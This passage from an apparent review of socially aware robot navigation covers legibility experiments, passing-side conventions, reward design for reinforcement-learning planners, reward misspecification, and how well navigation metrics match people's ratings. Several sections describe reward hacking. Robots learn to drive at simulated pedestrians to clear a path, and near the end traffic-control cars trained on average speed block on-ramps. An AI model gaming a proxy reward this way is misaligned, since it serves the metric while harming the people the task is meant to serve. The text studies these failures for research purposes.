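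Researchers showed 132 people online the first three quarters of the robot's journey in three clips, filmed from a customer's position. After each clip, viewers said whether the robot was heading for them, heading for the other person, or they were not sure. The legibility score was the share of correct answers, with 55% of the weight on the first clip, 27% on the second and 18% on the third. The 95% interval for the score was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary one. Viewers did better with the legible planner in the first two clips but not in the third, presumably because by then the robot's destination was clear from either path.

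The robot's destination matters in the restaurant because a customer wants to know whether it is bringing their order. The viewers also had a real choice between two answers. But they did not have to get out of the robot's way, so the study cannot show whether a clearer path would have helped them walk past it. Goyal and colleagues' hallway study shows what people did but not what they believed while doing it. A researcher could measure both by having walkers press a button for left or right as they approach the robot.

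Video tests also usually measure legibility for one observer at a time. Amirian and colleagues cite earlier work in which paths designed for one person helped that person infer the robot's goal but could make the goal harder for others to infer. In a crowd, a robot that swings left to make its intention clear to one walker may move towards another.

### Distracted walkers

Legibility formulas assume that someone is watching. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a larger λ, which makes the observer less sensitive to detours. If λ is 50 centimetres in the two-door example, veering early raises the observer's belief to only 62% after one metre, compared with 55% for driving straight. The advantage shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 7, so legible motion may do little for people looking at their phones.

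They tested this with another 45 people, who did the same sticker task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. These participants met only three of the planners, and the researchers compared them with the undistracted group from the first study. The distraction worked, as participants reported a mental demand of 8.6 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the first group, and walked at an average of 0.96 metres per second, compared with 1.11.

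| Planner, with distracted walkers | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 2.35 s | 0.24 |
| Adaptive side | 1.78 s | 0.23 |
| No signal | 0.81 s | 0.20 |

Distracted walkers no longer rated the planners differently, but they still moved differently around them. They accelerated less around Social Momentum than around the no-signal planner, and both signalling planners settled the passing side earlier. An evaluator with only the questionnaires would have concluded that legible motion made no difference to distracted people. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a robot's movement in their peripheral vision without consciously working out what it intends.

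A difference can be significant in one group and not in another by chance, so this result does not show that distraction changed the effect of legible motion. When the researchers tested directly whether distraction altered the differences between planners, they found no evidence of it on any measure. The distracted participants' ratings varied less from person to person, as if most had decided that the robot was fine and given it little more thought.

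Conflicts took longer to resolve with distracted walkers under all three planners, including the one that signalled nothing. Slower walking alone would lengthen these times by only about an eighth. The robot moved more abruptly around distracted walkers, and its share of the avoidance rose most with the no-signal planner, from 0.14 to 0.20, so it may have been making up for walkers who reacted less. The two groups were made up of different people, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

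Social Momentum's advantage in smoothness over the no-signal planner seemed to grow with walking speed. Among distracted people, the difference in average acceleration was 0.12 metres per second squared for slower walkers and 0.25 for faster ones. The overall test for an effect of speed was not significant, so the evidence is only tentative. Such a pattern would matter outside the laboratory, where people in a hurry are often looking at a phone. Both groups were young, with average ages of 22 and 24, and met one slow robot at a time. An older person might notice the robot later or find it harder to step aside, and in a crowd other people could block the view.

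### Does the robot need to keep to the customary side?

A robot can signal its passing side simply by using the one everybody expects. In Goyal and colleagues' first study, the robot and walker passed each other on the same side in 69% of encounters, far more often than chance. That figure includes the fixed-side planner, which chose a side at random. The figures were 81% for the destination planner and 76% for the no-signal planner, both of which left the choice to the walker. These are better estimates of people's own habit, and they suggest that a robot that always kept to the customary side would meet someone who chose the other side about one time in five.

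Following the custom did not make a planner perform better. The destination and no-signal planners followed it most often, yet people walked least smoothly around them. The fixed-side planner broke the custom in 51% of encounters but led to smoother walking and earlier agreement than either of those planners. In this hallway, a clear early signal evidently mattered more for coordination than choosing the customary side.

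The custom may still affect how people feel. The fixed-side planner had a higher discomfort score than the adaptive-side one, and its random choices often went against the custom. But they also often went against what the walker was about to do, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. If passing on one side is a convention in Bicchieri's sense, people mainly want to match each other, and the robot may learn more from the walker's own movement than from the general rule.

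Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues had 166 people watch four videos of a four-legged robot meeting someone in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. In one, the robot kept to the right, walked at a moderate speed and pointed its arm where it was going. Each of the other three left out one of these behaviours. Viewers ranked the complete version best and the version in which the robot did not keep right worst. They even rated that version less safe than the one in which the robot kept right but walked at 1.3 metres per second instead of 0.5.

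However, the robot that did not keep right walked down the middle of a narrow corridor, towards the oncoming person, so viewers may have disliked the obstruction more than the breach of custom. They had also just watched a video of people walking on the right, which reminded them of the rule. Ikeda and colleagues counted only the arm gestures as legibility, although they note that earlier researchers treated a move to the right as a signal. Their worst-ranked robot therefore lacked what Goyal and colleagues would call a legible passing side.

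The two results are compatible if people mainly object to a robot that takes neither side. To find out how much the custom itself adds, researchers would need to compare a robot that moves early and clearly to the left with one that does the same to the right. Goyal and colleagues recommend varying legibility and adherence to norms separately in this way.

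## Writing norms into rewards

A robot that learns by reinforcement can pick up social norms, such as making room or keeping to one side, only through its reward. The designer therefore has to decide how many points to deduct for each breach.

### How a policy is trained

Researchers call the result of training a policy. It takes in the robot's current situation and returns a movement. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a policy called SARL in simulation, and later papers often use it for comparison. The training went like this:

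1. The simulator places pedestrians around a circle eight metres across and sends each to the opposite side. ORCA, the planner that assumes each party will do half the avoiding, steers them.
2. ORCA also steers the robot for the first 3,000 runs. From these runs, a neural network learns to estimate the value of a situation, meaning the total reward the robot can expect from then on.
3. The robot then steers itself for 10,000 runs. At each step it compares 80 velocities, made up of five speeds in 16 directions. For each velocity it adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the situation that would follow, and it takes the velocity with the highest total.
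4. Sometimes it picks a velocity at random instead, so that it also tries movements it currently rates poorly. The share of random picks falls from 50% to 10% over the first 5,000 runs.
5. The program keeps comparing the network's estimates with the rewards that followed, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

This took about ten hours on a desktop processor. The ORCA runs only give the robot a starting point, and nobody ever shows it how to pass a person politely.

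SARL discounts delayed rewards. For a robot whose preferred speed is one metre per second, it multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each second of delay. This discount is the only incentive for speed, because the reward has no separate time penalty.

### The reward that later papers inherited

SARL's reward at each step depends on d, the gap between the edges of the robot and the nearest person:

- +1 for reaching the goal
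- −0.25 for a collision
- −0.1 + d/2 if the gap is under 0.2 metres
- 0 otherwise

The penalty for closeness is therefore 0.1 at the point of contact and falls to zero at 0.2 metres. The formula comes from CADRL, an earlier planner that a group at MIT described in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016). That paper gives the formula as −0.1 − d/2, which would make the penalty grow as the robot moved away. The minus sign before d/2 is presumably a misprint, since later papers have a plus sign.

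Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) still use the formula in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*. They keep the 0.2-metre limit but scale the penalty by the length of a time step. Their robot loses 0.05 points for a full second spent ten centimetres from someone. They also add small rewards for progress and for turning gently.

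### Brushing past or making a detour

Suppose a robot has to travel eight metres at one metre per second. Someone is standing beside the midpoint of its route, and driving straight ahead would leave a gap of 0.25 metres. To leave more room, the robot can drive in two straight legs that bend away from the person. With SARL's discount, the three paths below earn these totals:

| Path | Gap | Journey time | Total reward |
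|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.25 m | 8.00 s | 0.4305 |
| Small swerve | 0.45 m | 8.01 s | 0.4300 |
| Wide detour | 1.20 m | 8.22 s | 0.4205 |

The straight path earns the most reward. The wide detour takes less than a quarter of a second longer, but the robot gets no reward for the extra room, so any detour lowers its total.

If the straight path left a gap of 0.10 metres, the robot would lose 0.05 points for each step it spent that close. One such step, four seconds into the journey, would reduce the total to 0.398. The best path would swerve just enough to leave a gap of 0.20 metres, which would raise the total to 0.430. Swerving further would lower it again.

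CADRL's designers meant 0.2 metres as a lower limit on the gap between robots, but training turned it into a target. After the first stage of training, two simulated robots passed each other more than 0.4 metres apart, which Chen and colleagues describe as "too much slack". By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to 0.2 metres. In random tests with two robots, the average minimum gap was 0.199 metres.

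Hall's intimate distance extends to 0.46 metres, so the penalty applies to less than half of that range. A robot that passes a stranger at 0.25 metres loses no more points than one that passes at three metres.

Some papers train with one distance limit and evaluate with another. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) uses the inherited reward with its 0.2-metre limit, but counts discomfort whenever the robot comes within 0.5 metres of someone. It adds a penalty for sudden changes in how tightly the robot turns. Among 20 simulated pedestrians, this penalty reduced collisions from 12.9% of runs to 9.8%, but the discomfort rate rose from 7.6% to 9.0%. The reward still did not discourage the robot from coming closer to someone between 0.2 and 0.5 metres away.

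Van Der Meer and colleagues also evaluate at 0.5 metres. In their main test, even the version of their robot that did best on this measure spent about a tenth of its path within that distance.

### Keeping to one side

Chen, Everett and colleagues, who had developed CADRL, then tried to teach a robot which side to pass on. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that it is hard to specify exactly how people pass each other but easy to specify what they should not do. The researchers penalize their planner, SA-CADRL, by a fixed amount whenever the nearest other agent is in a forbidden position.

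For a robot that should keep right, the region for oncoming people is a rectangle that starts one metre ahead of the robot, ends four metres ahead, and extends two metres to its right. The penalty applies if someone in this rectangle is heading roughly towards the robot and the robot is still more than three metres from its goal. A second region, ahead and to the left, covers slower walkers whom the robot is about to overtake on the wrong side. A third covers people crossing the robot's path within two metres.

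CADRL had already developed habits without such penalties. Two identical robots passed each other on the right, but two robots of different sizes and speeds usually passed on the left. A version of SA-CADRL without the penalty passed on the right 90% of the time but usually overtook on the right as well, which mixes two customs. These habits helped the robots avoid each other, but a pedestrian would have had no reason to expect them.

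With the penalty, robots followed the intended custom much more consistently:

| Right-hand rule followed when | Two robots | Four robots |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 98% | 88% |
| Crossing | 85% | 71% |
| Overtaking | 83% | 70% |

A version trained for left-hand customs did about as well. Following the custom increased delays by about 20%, but the delays were short, with the average in the two-robot tests rising from 0.25 seconds to 0.31. Chen and colleagues counted a violation when a robot spent more than half a second in a forbidden position, so the test used the same definition of the norm as the reward.

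Making the penalised regions 30% smaller lengthened training from 700 episodes to 1,250 but hardly changed what the robot learned. Chen and colleagues explain that the desired behaviour lies outside the regions anyway. Size does matter for distance penalties, because the robot's best path runs along the edge of the penalised zone and shifts when the edge moves.

The two norms were also learned independently of each other. The robots that kept right still left very little room, passing an average of 0.2 metres apart at their closest.

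Chen and colleagues tested the right-hand version on a vehicle driving at 1.2 metres per second through a university building. It drove to ten randomly chosen goals, on average more than 50 metres apart, and about ten people a minute came within two metres of it. A safety driver walked behind and never had to intervene. The software added a comfort buffer to each pedestrian's measured size, so the vehicle kept more distance than the reward required. Chen and colleagues report that the vehicle "generally respected social norms", but give no ratings from the students and tourists it passed.

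### A reward shaped like personal space

A designer can also replace the 0.2-metre limit with a penalty that fades gradually. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon do this in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*. They surround each simulated pedestrian with a cost made of four overlapping Gaussian curves, one for each of Hall's zones:

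cost at distance r = sum over the four zones of A · exp(−(r − μ)²/2σ²)

| Zone | Centre μ | Width σ | Height A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.05 |

The result is about 0.52 at a quarter of a metre, 0.42 at 0.45 metres and 0.17 at 1.2 metres, so the robot can always lower the cost by moving further away. The program adds up the costs around everyone nearby and compresses the sum so that it stays below 1. It then takes a weighted average over a disc that extends five metres from the robot, giving more weight to places near the robot. The reward is based on how this average C changes from one step to the next:

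reward = −15 × (C now − C one step earlier)

The weighting is so broad that a spot at the edge of the disc still counts about a third as much as the robot's own position. The average therefore depends more on how many people are within five metres than on how close the nearest one is. This fits the researchers' observation that robots trained with this reward took wide arcs around the edge of the crowd.

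They compared it with three alternatives in two existing navigation networks. These are the results for one network, AttnGraph, when the robot crossed a circle with 15 pedestrians in it:

| Social part of the reward | Success | Average minimum distance | Time within 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.48 m | 11.1% |
| Distance threshold | 81% | 0.53 m | 8.8% |
| Relative speed | 86% | 0.55 m | 7.3% |
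| Gaussian mixture | 87% | 0.65 m | 6.6% |

In a corridor, the average minimum distance rose from 0.16 metres with no social reward to 0.67 metres with the Gaussian mixture. But 23% of the corridor runs still ended in a collision, and the distances include only runs in which the robot reached its goal.

Raising the weight above 15 made the robot keep further from people but reach its goal less often, because it avoided gaps it could have used. The researchers also tried stretching each person's cost field in the direction the person was walking, as planners with hand-written costs often do. This did worse, raising the time AttnGraph spent within 0.45 metres of someone from 6.6% to 11.7%. With either shape, the robot intruded about equally often in front of people and behind them.

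The researchers think the stretched field gives a less steady training signal because the penalty jumps whenever a pedestrian turns. If so, they chose the round field because robots learn better from it. The round field may not match what people want, since Neggers and colleagues' participants reacted differently to robots in front of them and behind them. The researchers plan to study human preferences.

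### Shaping with a potential

Rewarding changes in a quantity, as the Gaussian mixture does, has a well-known mathematical consequence. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for better situations. At each step the robot receives this extra reward:

shaping reward = γ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the discount factor for one step. When the extra rewards for a whole run are discounted and added up, every term cancels except those for the first and last situations:

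total shaping reward = γᵀ · Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

T is the number of steps. The starting situation is the same whatever the robot does, and designers can set the final potential to zero. Shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so it cannot change which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

Designers can use the result to avoid one kind of accident. If they simply gave the robot points for moving away from people, it could collect them endlessly by approaching someone and backing off again. With a potential, the robot loses points on the way in and regains the same number on the way out, apart from the discount.

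But a robot that loses points for crowding someone also gets them back when it leaves. If the rest of the reward doesn't account for personal space, neither will the best policy. Shaping can help a robot find a good policy sooner, but it can't add a norm to what counts as a good policy.

The Gaussian-mixture reward is almost potential-based. Its formula leaves out the discount factor γ, which was 0.99, so about 1% of the weighted cost at each step remains as a lasting penalty. Robots trained with this reward kept greater distances, probably more because of how it guided their learning than because of this small penalty.

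Zhang and colleagues use potential-based shaping in the small, dense arena described earlier. Their potential is:

Φ = −(weight × distance to goal) − η × (intimate-zone cost + personal-zone cost)

The factor η shrinks as more people surround the robot. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the invariance result applies to their robot, because the proof assumes a robot can observe its whole situation and theirs sees only part of it. They calculate the potential from the simulator's complete records and treat it as an aid that the robot needs only during training.

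They tested each part of the design by removing it. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision. Training had used 11 to 16 pedestrians.

| Version | 15 pedestrians | 19 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 95.6% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| Shaping with η fixed at 1 | 93.2% | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Shaping with η falling in crowds | 94.8% | 93.6% | 86.4% |

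Shaping made no clear difference at the crowd densities used in training. It helped in denser crowds, but mainly when η was allowed to fall. With 21 pedestrians, the full version's results also varied less between training runs. The paper does not report how often the robot entered people's intimate or personal zones, so it shows that the social term reduces collisions but not whether it reduces intrusions.

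Soualhi and colleagues raise the penalty where personal spaces overlap, to discourage the robot from cutting through a group, while Zhang and colleagues reduce the weight of each intrusion when many people are close. Zhang and colleagues do this to keep the penalties from outweighing the goal, though the result resembles the allowance that strangers make for each other in a full lift.

### Reward misspecification

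A reward is misspecified when it differs from what the designers want, so a policy can earn more points while behaving worse. One common cause is a missing term. In *SocNavGym*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual rewards suit collision avoidance better than social navigation. They say the penalty for getting too close to people uses an arbitrary distance threshold and ignores speed, whether people are talking to each other and which way they are facing. A robot therefore loses the same number of points whether it approaches someone from the front or from behind. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a reward learned from people's ratings.

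CADRL's reward contained nothing about sharing the work of avoidance, and during training a robot would often drive straight to its goal and leave the other to yield. To correct this, CADRL subtracted 0.1 from the training value whenever one robot was delayed by less than a second and the other by more than two. The paper calls this correction "crucial", but it is not in the four-part formula that later papers copied.

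A reward term can also capture only part of a norm. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) rewards a robot for slowing almost to a stop when a pedestrian crosses in front of it. It also penalises contact less if the robot has stopped or the person is outside the area in front of the robot, because the robot is then not fully responsible. But a robot that stops in a narrow passage may earn the reward for yielding while blocking the way.

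Arbitrary weights are another cause. The papers above set very different prices:

| Reward | Goal | Collision with a person | Closeness penalty starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL and SARL | +1 | −0.25 | 0.2 m |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | +1 | −0.5 | 0.2 m |
| SocNavGym's hand-written option | +1 | −1 | 0.6 m (default) |
| Gaussian mixture | +10 | −10 | No fixed limit |

These numbers determine how much risk the robot takes. Suppose a robot with SARL's reward can squeeze through a gap and arrive in eight seconds, or wait and arrive safely in nine. Waiting earns 0.387. Squeezing through earns 0.430 if it works and −0.164 if it ends in a collision after four seconds, so it has the higher expected reward whenever the risk of a collision is below about 7%. Nobody chose that threshold directly, and few people would accept that much risk to save a robot one second.

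Raising the penalty can cause the opposite problem, freezing. A robot that never moves scores zero. If the collision penalty in the same example were 10 points instead of 0.25, driving on would be better than never moving only when the risk of collision was below about 6%. In a dense crowd the robot might never find a gap that safe. Zhang and colleagues cite this effect of large collision penalties as a reason to use shaping.

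### Pedestrians who never feel annoyed

Simulated pedestrians usually follow ORCA or the social force model, so they step aside when a robot drives at them and then continue to their goals. The simulation does not record the discomfort this would cause real people, so a robot can learn to drive at people as a quick way to clear a path.

Many researchers prevent this by making the robot invisible to the pedestrians during training. Zhou and colleagues do so to stop the robot from learning to force people aside, and Van Der Meer and colleagues to make it take full responsibility for avoiding them. The latter group makes the robot visible for testing, which they consider more realistic.

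Results can depend a lot on whether simulated pedestrians can see the robot. When Chen and colleagues tested ORCA as the robot's planner in their simulator, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 43% of runs when pedestrians could not see it and 99% when they could, although ORCA also had a slightly larger safety margin in the second test. SARL succeeded in at least 99% of runs in both settings.

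A robot that is invisible to the simulated people also gains nothing by showing early which side it will take. Because nobody responds to it, it cannot learn that a small move at eight metres would lead the other person to adjust, so training gives it no reason to become legible.

In *SINRL* (2025), which uses a reward from earlier work by Flögel and colleagues, the simulated pedestrians score the robot instead. Everyone within a certain radius gives it this reward at each step:

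reward from one person = −(weight × difference in speed) − (penalty if the robot is inside their personal space)

This gives the pedestrians something like a capacity for annoyance, but the designer still decides what annoys them. Under this formula, a person standing still is annoyed by any robot that drives past, even at a comfortable distance, and is less annoyed the slower it goes. A real person might prefer the robot to pass quickly.

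### Tuning the weights

Designers can reply that they don't expect the first set of weights to be right. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* notes that its weights can be tuned to trade efficiency against social compliance. Chen and colleagues say the same of the side-passing penalty, and Soualhi and colleagues describe their weight as a knob. On this view, the reward can produce a range of behaviours, and operators can choose different settings for a hospital robot and a warehouse robot.

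Researchers can also report each metric separately, so that a high total does not hide a poor result and readers can decide which metrics matter most to them. Van Der Meer and colleagues list eight. In their main test, a planner called DRA-MPPI stayed more than half a metre from people for 93.5% of its path, more than any other planner, but ran out of time in 18.5% of runs. The most considerate version of their own planner kept that distance for 90.1% of its path and ran out of time in 4.0% of runs.

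Zhou and colleagues combine their measures into an overall score but also report each one separately. Safety counts for 40% of the overall score, success for 25%, comfort for 15%, smoothness for 12% and efficiency for 8%. With 20 pedestrians, their smoothness penalty raised the overall score from 0.55 to 0.68, while the comfort score fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Someone who gave comfort a much larger weight could judge the penalty differently from the same results.

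These replies deal with arbitrary weights better than with missing terms. If the reward treats two people who are talking as separate individuals, no distance weight will teach a robot to avoid driving between them. Tuning also requires evidence from pedestrians, because a designer can increase the weight until the robot passes at 0.65 metres instead of 0.48 without knowing whether that is far enough.

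## Do the standard metrics agree with people?

Only pedestrians can say whether a robot that passes at 0.65 metres leaves enough room. But *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* describes survey-based research on comfort as rare and minimum distance as the most popular comfort metric. Relying on such metrics makes sense only if people like the robots that score well on them.

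### What papers report

The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* compares more than 100 reinforcement learning papers from 2017 to 2025 and counts how many use each metric.

| Metric | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% |
| Collision rate | 57% |
| Navigation time | 34% |
| Separation distance | 30% |
| Comfort or intrusion | 27% |
| Timeout rate | 11.7% |
| Path length | 9% |
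| Naturalness of movement | 1.9% |
| Smoothness of velocity | 1.9% |

Yielding, queuing and lift etiquette each appear once or twice. The survey uses "comfort" in this table for metrics that compute how often or how closely the robot approached people, so these are further measures of distance and don't involve asking anyone how they felt. Only about half of the papers tested their method on a physical robot, and the rest had no real pedestrians to ask.

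Recent papers continue the pattern. Van Der Meer and colleagues report eight metrics and label one as social: the share of the path on which the robot is more than half a metre from everyone.

### Social work

A more ambitious metric, social work, adds up the social force model's pushes between the robot and the people and obstacles along its path. It combines closeness and duration, unlike work in physics, which is force multiplied by distance. With the model's published values, one second at half a metre from someone adds about as much as ten seconds at 1.2 metres.

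A total like this favours short runs. Martini, Ostuni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a planner with no social cost often kept its total down by rushing past people, at a high risk of collision. They therefore divide the total by the number of steps, and *RESONATE* divides it by the number of seconds. But a robot can lower an average by waiting somewhere far from everyone.

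Martini and colleagues also penalize social work in their planner, then use it to score the planner's paths. *Navigating the Crowd* (2026) similarly plans with social forces and reports social work per step. Low scores in such tests mainly show that the planner is consistent with the metric.

### Sorting the same runs twice

*Metrics vs Surveys* tests how well metrics match people's judgements. The researchers recorded a small wheeled robot in eight scenarios, such as passing someone in a corridor or turning a blind corner. They ran each scenario three times, with planners set up to be more or less considerate. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched the 24 runs as animations seen from above and rated the robot from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. In every scenario their ratings differed significantly between the three runs,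 so they were not rating at random.

The researchers computed eleven metrics for each run:

- time to goal, path length, average speed and total change of heading
- social work, both in total and per second
- average distance to the nearest person
- the share of time in each of Hall's four zones

A clustering program then split the 24 runs into two groups twice, once using people's ratings and once using the metrics. If the metrics reflect what people respond to, the two groupings should mostly match.

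The adjusted Rand index measures how far they do. It considers every pair of runs and checks whether the two sortings agree about that pair, either by putting both runs in the same group or by separating them. It then corrects for chance:

adjusted Rand index = (share of pairs agreed on − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Identical sortings score 1 and random ones score about 0. Suppose the ratings split the 24 runs into groups of 12 and 12, the metrics split them into 11 and 13, and 21 runs land in matching groups. The two sortings then agree on 213 of the 276 pairs, or 77%. Random groups of these sizes would agree on about 50%, so the index is 0.54.

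With all eleven metrics, the index was −0.04, which is no better than chance. In the example, the index would have this value if only 13 of the 24 runs landed in matching groups.

Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers scaled the data. They rescaled each metric within each scenario so that the best of the three runs always scored 1, but they divided people's ratings by five. If people disliked all three runs at the blind corner, their ratings would all be low, but the best run on each metric would still score 1.

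### Why the best of 2,047 sets looks too good

The researchers tested all 2,047 possible sets of the eleven metrics. The best set, with an index of 0.54, consisted of average speed, social work per second, average distance to the nearest person, and time in the intimate and personal zones. The next three sets scored 0.42, 0.42 and 0.31, and the researchers treated anything below 0.3 as too weak to count.

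The 0.54 figure probably overstates the agreement, because the researchers chose the winning set using the same 24 runs on which they measured its agreement with people. Sorting the runs into two groups by coin toss would match people's groups on at least 21 of the 24 runs about once in 3,600 attempts. In 2,047 independent attempts, the chance of at least one match that good would be about 43%.

Because the sets share metrics, they amount to far fewer than 2,047 separate attempts, so luck is less likely to explain the whole result than the 43% suggests. To find out how much luck does explain, researchers would have to choose a set using some runs and test it on others. The paper lists the small number of runs as a limitation and the use of larger datasets as planned work.

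### Which metrics tracked the ratings

The researchers also compared each metric with each of the four ratings, which avoids selecting the best of thousands of sets. Metrics based on distance did best. Average distance to the nearest person and time in Hall's zones correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight, while average speed correlated only with foresight.

Social work did not correlate consistently with any of the ratings, although social work per second was in the winning set. Only time to goal reflected smoothness; total change of heading should have, but did not. With 44 pairings of a metric and a rating, about two would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

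People watching from above may also have missed some of what matters to a walker. In the virtual reality study by Agrawal and colleagues, two versions of the robot passed the nearest walker at the same 0.95 metres, but one changed lanes earlier. From the walker's position, people rated the early version higher on words such as "warm" and "friendly" (3.50 out of 7, against 3.15). From overhead, the ratings were almost equal (3.99 and 3.90). Minimum distance would not distinguish the two versions either, so a distance metric may agree better with people watching an animation than with people in the corridor.

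### Rated by the people who were there

*RESONATE* avoids this problem by asking people who walked near the real robot. The researchers ran each of eight planners five times in each of eight scenarios, for 320 runs in total. The 30 participants rated safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight from 1 to 5, and the overall rating is the average of the four.

Six of the planners were versions of two basic ones, the dynamic window approach (DWA) and MPPI, which plans further ahead by comparing many possible paths. The researchers tested each of these two with no social cost, with a Gaussian cost field around people, and with social work as a cost. The remaining two planners were ORCA and the social force model on its own.

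In the narrow turn scenario, the robot turns a corner into a passage just as a person comes out of it. The robot then drives to a goal near a second person. The distances in the table are measured edge to edge and averaged over the run.

| Planner | Runs completed | Average distance to nearest person | Social work per second | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 5.99 | 3.85 |
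| MPPI with social work | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| Social force model | 4 of 5 | 0.45 m | 6.48 | 3.45 |
| MPPI with Gaussian cost | 3 of 5 | 0.47 m | 4.57 | 3.33 |
| DWA with Gaussian cost | 5 of 5 | 0.50 m | 4.82 | 3.05 |
| DWA | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 4.84 | 2.70 |
| ORCA | 1 of 5 | 0.60 m | 10.68 | 2.44 |
| DWA with social work | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 3.04 | 2.38 |

DWA with social work kept the greatest distance and produced the least social work, yet people rated it lowest. It failed in four of its five runs because it stopped halfway round the corner when the person appeared. Its one successful run took 54.9 seconds, while MPPI with social work averaged 16.5 seconds.

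Getting stuck probably improved this planner's social metrics. *RESONATE* includes failed runs in these metrics, and a robot that stands at a corner while people walk elsewhere adds many seconds of ample distance to its average. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* leaves failed runs out, but under that rule this planner's score would come from a single run. Under either rule, the social metrics would not show that the robot had blocked the way.

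People gave this planner 3.62 for safety, the third-highest score of the eight planners, but 1.00 for naturalness, the lowest possible score. The distance metric was therefore a fair guide to how safe people felt, but it did not reflect how unnatural the robot seemed to them.

Ratings of naturalness also show that change of heading is a poor measure of smoothness. In a scenario where two people crossed the robot's path, DWA with social work turned through a total of 3.4 radians and ORCA through 13.4. People still rated ORCA more natural, at 2.5 against 1.3, because DWA with social work stuttered. Change of heading doesn't capture stuttering, since a robot can keep stopping and starting in a straight line without turning.

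### The same planner rated best

In another scenario, called mixed, the robot crosses a room with one person standing still, one crossing near its start and one passing near its goal. DWA with social work completed all five runs, and people rated it highest of the eight planners, at 3.70. They rated the social force model lowest, at 2.04. It completed two runs and had the greatest average distance, 0.78 metres, and the least social work per second, 1.27. In both scenarios, people gave the lowest rating to the planner that did best on both social metrics.

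Distance and ratings agreed better when two parties passed in a hallway, where the rank correlation between average distance and overall rating across the eight planners was about 0.6. It was about −0.3 at the narrow turn and about −0.5 in one of the crossing scenarios. None of these correlations is distinguishable from chance with only eight planners, but they don't support the idea that one relationship holds in every setting.

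Five runs per combination are too few to settle most of these comparisons. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found significant differences in average distance in only two scenarios, one of them the mixed room, and none in social work. Each average rating at the narrow turn comes from at most ten individual ratings, so some of the gap between 2.38 and 3.85 could be chance. The only significant difference in ratings was in naturalness at the narrow turn, where people rated DWA with social work below both versions of MPPI, with and without social work.

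Social work matches people's ratings better when it is used to compare versions of the same planner. For both DWA and MPPI, the version with the least social work also had the highest or joint-highest friendliness score in the hallway and the first crossing scenario. This pattern did not hold at the narrow turn, where people rated DWA with social work slightly less friendly than plain DWA.

### From correlation to optimisation

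Researchers who find that a metric correlates with comfort may want to use it as a reward or cost. For distance, the reasoning would go like this:

1. In recorded runs, people were more comfortable when the robot kept a greater distance.
2. The distance itself made them comfortable, and not something that happened to accompany it.
3. The relationship still holds for whatever a robot does to increase its distance.
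4. Increasing the distance does not worsen anything else that people mind.
5. Therefore, a robot that maximises distance will make people as comfortable as possible.

The standard metrics correlate moderately with people's judgments. *Metrics vs Surveys* found this in animations, and *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) reports low to moderate agreement between personal-space metrics and human scores.

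Distance may also only correlate with what people like. A considerate robot often ends up further away because it moves aside early, and people may be responding to the early move. Agrawal and colleagues' two versions show that timing can affect ratings even when the distance stays the same. If timing is what matters, a robot could improve its score by swerving late and sharply to gain distance, without improving anyone's experience.

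The least safe assumption is that the correlation will hold for new behaviour, because optimisation produces behaviour that was rare in the runs where researchers found the correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this precise by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy serves the true goal worse than the ordinary behaviour did.

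One example in the paper is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while drivers on the ramps remained stuck. By the paper's measure of commuting time, the result was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving.

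Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement a proxy can guarantee:

guaranteed gain in the true goal = (gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

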